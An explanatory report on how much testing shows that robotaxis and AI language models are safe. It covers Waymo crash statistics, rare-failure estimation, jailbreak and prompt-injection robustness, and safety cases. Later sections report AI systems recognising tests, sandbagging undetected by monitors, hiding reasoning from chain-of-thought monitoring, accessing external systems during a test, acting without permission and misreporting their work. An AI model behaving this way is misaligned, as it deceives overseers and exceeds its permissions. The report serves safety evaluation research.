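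The two studies agree closely, at 81% and 82% fewer injury crashes, but this is partly a coincidence. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. The gap is wider in San Francisco, at 6.71 against 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense streets, whereas IIHS uses the average for the whole urban area. Waymo also counts more injury crashes involving its own cars, 0.67 per million miles against 0.28, because it includes minor injuries that IIHS judged people would not have reported. Each study is internally consistent, and even the least favourable combination, Waymo's higher count for its cars and the lower IIHS rate for humans, gives a reduction of 55%.

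The studies are not independent in every respect. Both rely on Waymo for the mileage and for the descriptions of its crashes.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo's cars seldom run into other vehicles but are still hit by other drivers. In the IIHS data, their rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and that reduction could be due to chance. The data hub lists about 182 injury crashes, of which 88 were rear-end collisions.

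Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the mistakes that the review attributes to Waymo's cars involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One car ran over the foot of a teenager who had gotten out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

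*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, November 2026) compared types of crash instead of rates, so it could include companies that publish no mileage. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into the categories that federal statistics use for human drivers. Two types made up a clearly smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half the human figure, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 56% of the human figure.

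This fits Waymo's figures, in which injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% and single-vehicle ones by 97%. But a low share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't show a low crash rate, because a fleet that had every other type of crash twice as often as human drivers would also have a low share.

The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about crash descriptions that companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Using the descriptions, the language model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact records to decide which vehicle hit the other.

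### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The IIHS data still allow an estimate of the expected number of deaths.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a Waymo through 2024. News reports describe two between then and June 2026:

- In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit an empty, legally stopped Waymo in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. NBC Bay Area described it as a fatal multi-car collision.
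- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit him and drove away, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reported.

There may be others, although a death involving a driverless car would be unlikely to escape the press.

For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the same areas, again excluding freeways, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars were in two.

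Waymo's two fatal crashes are a third of the roughly six expected at the human rate over the same distance. The 95% range for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance. Waymo's cars probably have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers, but the evidence falls just short of establishing this at 95% confidence.

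The human rate is only a rough match because it is an average over whole urban areas, weighted by where people drive rather than where Waymo does. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Deaths are less likely at low speeds, so the right benchmark could be lower. If human drivers would have been in only three fatal crashes, a count of two would be unremarkable. But if dense streets are more dangerous and the benchmark should be nine, the chance of two or fewer would be only 0.6%.

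With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to reach 95% confidence, a distance it probably passed within weeks of the June cut-off. However, announcing success as soon as the record looks good enough would be optional stopping. Another fatal crash soon followed. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is not among the benchmark cities, but if the crash counted, the required distance would rise to about 352 million miles.

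A test planned in advance would take longer. If Waymo's true fatal crash rate is a third of the human rate, a plan with an 80% chance of success needs about 415 million miles and allows four fatal crashes. If it is half the human rate, the plan needs about 880 million miles. The Center for Auto Safety podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* puts the shortfall in Waymo's data at about a billion miles. That estimate is reasonable if Waymo is modestly safer than human drivers, but too pessimistic if it is much safer. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

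The result for serious injuries became clear sooner because they are about ten times as common as deaths among human drivers and the reduction was larger. Applying the same 95% reduction to deaths would be a mistake, because it would imply an average of 0.3 fatal crashes over this distance and about a 4% chance of two or more. A car that rarely causes a severe crash can still be hit at high speed by another driver.

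Neither of the two crashes suggests that the Waymo drove badly. Koopman, in an article on blame, objects to saying "no fatal crashes" when the speaker means no fatal crashes that were the robotaxi's fault. Counting only at-fault crashes for both Waymo and human drivers would reduce Waymo's count to zero. If it also halved the expected number to three, the chance of a zero count would be 5%, and the evidence would be about as strong as it is with all crashes counted.

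Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar causes of death, such as speeding, but they cannot reveal new kinds of fatal error that only an automated car would make.

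### Objections to the comparison

Koopman considers Waymo's claims "overstated" and expects that it will take years to learn the net effect of robotaxis at scale. The Center for Auto Safety's notes to an October podcast episode with him (2026) list the main objections. Waymo responds to most of them on its data hub, with varying success.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles combine many software versions. Waymo replies that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, that researchers routinely pool different versions of other safety technologies, and that it assesses every release separately before use. According to an earlier version of Waymo's hub, the total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and the reduction in injury crashes was already 82%. The reduction could not have stayed at that level if the next 100 million miles had gone much worse. This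 is good evidence against a gradual decline in safety, but the pooled figures would not reveal a rare and deadly fault in a recent update.

Waymo's remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation. The company says an independent audit found this programme in line with industry practice. The crash record covers the cars and staff working together, so the help hardly matters for the crash comparison. Forecasts based on that record might not hold, though, if each remote worker had to look after many more cars.

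A small part of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from cars driving with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved empty cars, and 19% of those may have injured someone, compared with 45% of crashes with passengers. If crashes involving empty cars had been as likely to injure someone as those with passengers, the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Jang found that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%.

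Waymo's benchmark for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people. The company says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. In the earlier table of invented benchmarks, a sober driver in a new car had three-eighths of the average crash rate on the same streets. Applying that ratio lowers the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 22, still far above Waymo's three. Expected fatal crashes fall from six to about two, which is what Waymo had.

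Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model vehicles with human drivers, and 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles overall.

Robotaxis are harder to compare with professional drivers. A 2026 report claimed that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries in New York than the for-hire vehicles they would replace. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. Such a result could come from the New York taxi figures that Koopman and Wagner used, which give one crash with a death or serious injury per 134 million miles, compared with Waymo's one per 90 million. But that would make taxi drivers nearly 30 times as safe as the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, so the two sources almost certainly define or record serious injuries differently. Waymo says that no public data allow a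 proper comparison.

Critics also distrust benchmarks from the pandemic years, when driving was unusual. Teoh and colleagues found that leaving out 2021 did not change their overall results.

A robotaxi can cause a crash without touching another vehicle. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car that swerved round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, Understanding AI reported. Waymo replies that its data include every crash in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, but it leaves out crashes in which its car makes no contact, because police data do not list human drivers who were not in the collision either. That is consistent, but it favours Waymo if robotaxis block traffic more often than people do. These figures also omit cases in which a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus or drives into a flood,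 unless someone is hurt.

**New cities and larger fleets.** In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn another set of unusual situations into real problems. Waymo now serves 15 American cities, but its comparison covers five areas, none with much snow. The company argues that good results so far increase confidence in its process for approving expansion. That is fair, but the crash rate for Denver in January can't be inferred from confidence in the process, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

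### What other operators publish

No other company has a comparable result. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data on both, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

According to the technology blog DSHR (2026), Tesla has confirmed about 380,000 driverless miles in its first year of robotaxi service, which is less than Waymo drives in a day. A fleet that crashed at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have a 24% chance of having none, so even a record with no injury crashes would be very weak evidence of safety. Tesla also withholds the descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were or what caused them.

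*Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR, 2026) recounts press estimates that put the crash rate of Tesla's Austin service at four times that of human drivers. The cars in that estimate had safety monitors on board, who may prevent crashes, and the human figure may leave out minor collisions that Tesla has to report. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform without monitors.

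Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and May Mobility reported two, some of them with a safety driver in the vehicle. Crash rates cannot be calculated from these counts without mileage. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, enough for a meaningful comparison of serious injuries, but the government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove public posts about crashes.

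Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, but legislation in Congress has stalled.

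## Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running code, sending email or buying things.

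If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in ten million and has a billion conversations a day, it will give dangerous advice about 100 times a day. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would show that the failure rate is below about one in 3,300, which would still allow 300,000 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also predicts that failures developers never saw in testing will become prominent after release.

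Showing that the failure rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million conversations without a failure. Running these conversations is far easier than driving 275 million miles, since users at this scale have 30 million conversations in about 43 minutes. Judging the answers is harder, and developers usually have another language model do it. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, it will raise 300 false alarms that people will have to check. If it overlooks harmful answers, the measured failure rate will be too low.

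### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model's failure can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlucky random sample of its output. The overall failure rate depends on both, and Zhao and colleagues' formula for traffic scenarios also applies here, with prompts in place of scenario types.

Safety tests often sample only one or a few answers for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests miss. The researchers gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. They compared a single answer, built from the most probable token at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

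| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied at 1.6% differed by ten percentage points after repeated sampling, so a short test can fail to show which model is safer.

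### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to predict failures at a scale much larger than the test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even if the query has never produced a failure, much as a near miss is evidence of risk without a crash.

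They then use extreme value theory to predict how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the method assumes that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase.

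| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A model that looked safe in the test would thus receive, among a million user queries, one that triggers the behaviour about 7% of the time. The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the test figure for 1,000 queries had by chance been one in 33,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 370 instead of one in 60.

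Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

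Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for a key piece of information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether more than half the answers to the riskiest query would contain it.

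The method also predicts aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one answer. This risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

The experiments covered deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but nobody can check this before release. The forecast would also miss a failure that only a rare phrase triggers, if none of the ten riskiest test queries contains anything like that phrase.

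*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model so that its highest risk scores fall closer to the predicted line. The method makes a change only when it lowers the risk score on the task concerned. A more predictable model would be easier to approve, provided the training also makes failures predictable on tasks it did not include.

### Estimating rare outputs directly

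The main forerunner of this work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), studied much smaller models. It tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure these probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

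Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias this search introduced. Activation extrapolation didn't need to find such inputs. Its best version split the model's internal activity on each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. For example, if a model's failure depended on a secret code, a search might never find the code, even though the probability of failure could still be easy to calculate.

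Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found both problems in practice. For the rarest tokens, searches often found no example and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining the parts avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats them as independent when they are not. Which error is worse depends on the use. A regulator worried about a catastrophe may prefer an overestimate, while a team that must investigate every alarm may not.

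These experiments used models with at most four layers and failures consisting of a single token, which a developer could filter out. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer of any kind. They steered a model towards harmful answers by changing its internal activity, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of containing any harmful answer. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

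The correction is more reliable for language models than for traffic simulations, because developers can calculate exactly how probable an answer is under both versions of the model but can only estimate how probable a given cut-in is on a real street. Testing the model itself also requires no simulator. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which few outsiders have, and it still depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

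Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered version of the model to produce them. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples from the smaller of their two models, estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. They tested events whose probability they could verify, such as the appearance of certain tokens, and the larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters. As with the traffic simulations, the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model misses one type of failure.

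Other recent methods try to use a limited budget better:

- *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the budget on continuing promising partial answers, which resembles the staged approach of subset simulation.
- *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) deals with models that pass nearly every question in a benchmark. Their remaining failures cluster in certain kinds of question, so the method samples those more often and corrects for it.
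- *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a few answers per prompt, and similarities between prompts, to choose which ones to sample more deeply. This is a form of debug testing.

### Users who search for failures

All these estimates assume some distribution of prompts. Few people try to make a robotaxi crash, but many users try to make language models misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. One that would arise by chance once in a billion conversations could be used thousands of times a day after someone posts it online, so the average failure rate in past use is a poor measure of this risk.

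OpenAI therefore also measures how well models withstand repeated attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, counts a model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of *n* attempts, which is a much stricter measure than the average. In a separate test of prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the lower rate and about 330 at the higher one. With 1,000 tries, the attacker would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once against the better model.

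Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer tries, while one who repeats an attack that the model reliably recognises may never succeed. OpenAI tested attackers that adapt over several turns, including some unlike those it had used in training, and found the new model more robust than earlier ones. These jailbreak tests left out OpenAI's production safeguards, which make a successful attack harder. The results apply only to the attackers tested, and a new kind of attack could work far more often.

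### Use that keeps changing

A robotaxi company can add up its miles by city and weather, but people's uses of a general model change faster and aren't confined to a comparable set of conditions. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Astra's chat records from those first weeks would have provided little evidence of how an agent behaves when it works unattended.

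A change in how a model is used can matter as much as rain did in the earlier example of two cities. Suppose a model fails in one in 10 million chats and one in 10,000 agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 0.1% of its use, it fails about once in 5 million uses. If they grow to 10%, it fails about once in 99,000 uses, even though the model is the same.

Even small changes in wording can make a model much more likely to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Developers who test only one wording therefore learn little about how the model will respond when someone else words the request differently.

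A set of many wordings is more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%, but both groups came from the same source, and the predicted group was only about twice as large as the first. Jones and colleagues also did not test changes in use. They suggest building tests from past queries and updating the forecast during deployment, which would detect gradual changes but would not help with a new product on its first day.

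### Long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task. If a task takes 1,000 actions and each has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm, about one such task in 1,000 will cause serious harm. Tests of single answers can miss this risk, and they also miss sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination.

Testing agents on whole tasks costs much more than testing conversations. If each conversation cost one cent to test and each task cost $10, 30 million trials would cost $300,000 for conversations and $300 million for tasks. Agent tests also need realistic files, accounts and websites that the agent can damage without hurting anyone. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks drawn from its own staff's use. If there had been no failures, the results would have indicated a failure rate below about one in 18,000. But a monitor did flag serious misaligned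 behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developers intended, about half as often for GPT-6 Astra as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether either rate is acceptable.

As in traffic simulations with many random details, importance sampling gets harder as tasks get longer, because every token multiplies a run's weight by another ratio. If the altered model's probability for each token differs from the original's by 0.1%, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. This is a serious obstacle because rare failures could do the most damage in agents.

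Testing agents can also be dangerous, as road testing is. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of this kind while strengthening its safeguards.

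### Models that recognise a test

Statistical testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking company or a temptation that seems too convenient, and behave better than usual. More tests of the same kind will not solve this. Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. If it completes 30,000 tests without a failure, only 300 of them are informative, and the bound on its failure rate is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. If it detects every test, the results provide no bound.

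OpenAI looks for what it calls metagaming, where a model reasons about how its developers will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI can measure this only when the model writes the reasoning in its chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control that text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A fall in recorded metagaming could therefore mean that the model does it less or that it writes less of it down.

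Models might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, its monitors did not notice. According to the system card, quoted in the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI would "likely be unable to catch it" if the model did this covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked, though this is a suspicion rather than a measured result. OpenAI replies that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But the evidence for that reply comes partly from the kind of tests that a model might recognise.

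Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the model could encounter in use. A method that did this by analyzing the model's internal activity might detect a hidden tendency toward such actions without the need to stage a convincing test. So far, such methods have worked only for single-token outputs from tiny models.

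### How developers decide that they have tested enough

Developers of the most capable models rely largely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook for severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, and the company still released it. Reaching the threshold triggered extra safeguards, including encrypting the model's files, monitoring everything it does with tools, and requiring it to pass alignment tests before staff can use it.

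The threshold is more like the integrity levels for cars and aircraft than an acceptance criterion. It determines how much protection a model needs based on the harm it could do, but it does not set a maximum rate of harm, so nobody can use it to calculate how many tests are enough.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European Union rules, comes closer to defining harm. It covers scenarios in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This definition specifies severity but not frequency. If society would tolerate one such incident in 1,000 years, a model with a billion conversations a day could cause no more than one in about 365 trillion conversations.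 Demonstrating that rate by counting failures would take over a quadrillion conversations, so testing alone is even less practical here than in aviation.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had outside testers search for jailbreaks, and it worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, on prompt injection. When testing lasts for a fixed period, the meaning of a clean result depends on how much the testers could do in that time. A team that tries 100 attacks has a 19% chance of finding a weakness that one attack in 476 would expose, while a team with time for 1,000 has an 88% chance. Reports of outside testing are therefore more informative if they include the number of attempts and the testers' access as well as the number of days.

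The Astra system card is fairly frank about the limits of its evidence. An update on 9 September stated that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The main safety benchmark is debug testing, in the terms used earlier, because OpenAI built it from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent ordinary use.

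### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

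*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had missed the company's safety standard. Shelving it meant giving up a model that was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The tests had value in the decision theorist's sense because their result changed what the company did.

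The comparison with a predecessor resembles GAMAB, except that GAMAB lets a system be worse at one thing if it makes up for this elsewhere. OpenAI seems to have treated honesty and staying within permission as separate requirements, an approach Koopman recommends for cars. Comparing models is practical because developers can run the same tests on both and don't need an agreed rate of acceptable harm. But it assumes that the earlier model was safe. Developers could also approve a long series of models that each looked no worse than the last, within the margin of error, and end up with one much worse than the first.

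The case is better evidence about common failures than rare ones. Dishonest reports and unauthorised actions were frequent enough to appear in OpenAI's tests. A model that deleted a customer's database once in ten million tasks but otherwise behaved well could have passed those tests.

### Compared with driving

Driving has a clearer safety criterion than language models do. People agree that fewer deaths and injuries per mile are better, though they disagree about which human drivers to use as the benchmark, and police reports provide a human rate for comparison. Language models write code, discuss medicine and comfort lonely people, and no single unit of exposure or human benchmark covers all of these uses. Some of the worst harms they could cause have never happened, so those harms have no historical rate.

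Language model developers and robotaxi companies each have an advantage in data. Developers of language models can record billions of conversations, rerun any of them exactly, as often as they like, and calculate the probability that the model gives a particular answer. A robotaxi company can do none of this with real traffic. But a chat log seldom shows what happened afterwards. If a model gives someone bad medical advice, its developer may never learn whether the person followed it, whereas a serious car crash usually leads to a police report. Waymo's record on serious crashes is therefore stronger evidence about actual harm than any count of a model's harmful answers.

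Testing methods for driving apply best to agents with narrow jobs. Suppose a shop uses an agent only to issue refunds of up to $100, with no access to other systems. These limits work like an ODD, past orders provide an operational profile, and the accounts show every wrong payment. If the agent handled 30,000 randomly chosen cases with no wrong refund, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. The shop would have to repeat the test if it changed the model, and the figure might no longer hold if customers learned to trick the agent.

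## Sufficiency: how the decision to release is made

The evidence is sufficient when, taken together, it justifies releasing a particular version of a system for a stated use, such as carrying passengers in one city at up to 45 miles per hour except in snow. Whoever makes that judgement has to consider missing evidence as well as test results. A robotaxi that had driven 275 million miles without a death would pass the simplest mileage test, but the evidence could still be insufficient if its developers knew that it drives past stopped school buses, or if they had replaced its cameras the week before.

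### How nine practitioners decide

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test ADSs, each at a different company, in six countries. The interviewees described several ways of deciding when to stop, which they usually combined:

- **Requirements:** they compare the results with requirements written before the test campaign began.
- **Coverage and performance:** they look at the share of scenarios tested, collisions, success rates and similar measures.
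- **Data saturation:** they stop when they have enough driving data and the car keeps behaving as expected while the miles add up.
- **Mileage stages:** one engineer's company releases its system in steps, each with a mileage target.
- **Experience:** two interviewees rely partly on engineering judgement when the boundary is unclear.
- **Time and budget:** two said that limited time and resources affect how much testing they do.

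Data saturation is weak evidence about rare failures. Koopman's vehicle with 100,000 types of surprise would have a nearly constant failure rate over a billion miles. Running out of time or money provides no evidence about the car.

None of the nine interviewees reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria for the whole vehicle. One organised the evidence into a formal safety argument but still found it hard to define "safe enough", partly because doing so involves ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Another treated official certification scenarios as a minimum and human crash statistics as a higher standard.

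The study is small, and Song and colleagues found seven of the nine interviewees through their contacts. They did not check the answers against company records, and no interviewee was based in the United States, where Waymo operates. Other companies may have better methods.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly. They explain why the evidence supports each claim and why the narrower claims together establish the main one. Reviewers then look for flaws in the claims, evidence and reasoning.

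The following fragment, with invented figures, concerns what a robotaxi does after hitting someone.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car drags a person after a collision less than once per billion miles |
| Argument | A person ends up under or against the car at most once per 50 million miles, and the car then wrongly moves in fewer than 1 in 20 cases |
| Evidence | Crash records for the first figure, and 60 track tests with a dummy, in which the car always stayed still, for the second |

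The arithmetic is correct, since the rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 20 for 60 tests without a failure. But suppose a reviewer notices that the car hit the dummy head-on in every test. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. If the new car made the same mistake in a third of real cases, it would drag someone about once per 150 million miles, nearly seven times the limit, and the 60 tests would not have revealed the problem.

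The developers could make the car stay still after any contact with a person until a remote assistant has checked the scene, then repeat the tests with impacts from other directions. This raises a new doubt, because staying still can also injure someone, as when a Waymo stayed on a teenager's foot for more than eight minutes. The developers would have to widen the claim to cover both moving and staying still when the car shouldn't, and show how quickly remote assistants can work out what it should do.

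Different claims need different kinds of evidence. Burton notes in the University of York post that mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for precisely defined properties of limited components, such as parts of the planning software. A proof that the planner always keeps a safe distance from objects the vehicle has detected would not rule out hitting a pedestrian the cameras missed.

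### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system, so they may look for evidence that it is acceptably safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation.

The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but it missed the serious risk of the kind of fuel fire that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A robotaxi company with millions of uneventful miles could easily make the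 same assumption.

Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that the operators would write themselves and call "risk cases". People outside the project could also review the case, and developers could test these reviewers by planting errors in it. If reviewers found eight of ten planted errors and 12 real ones, about three real errors would probably remain, or more if real errors are harder to find.

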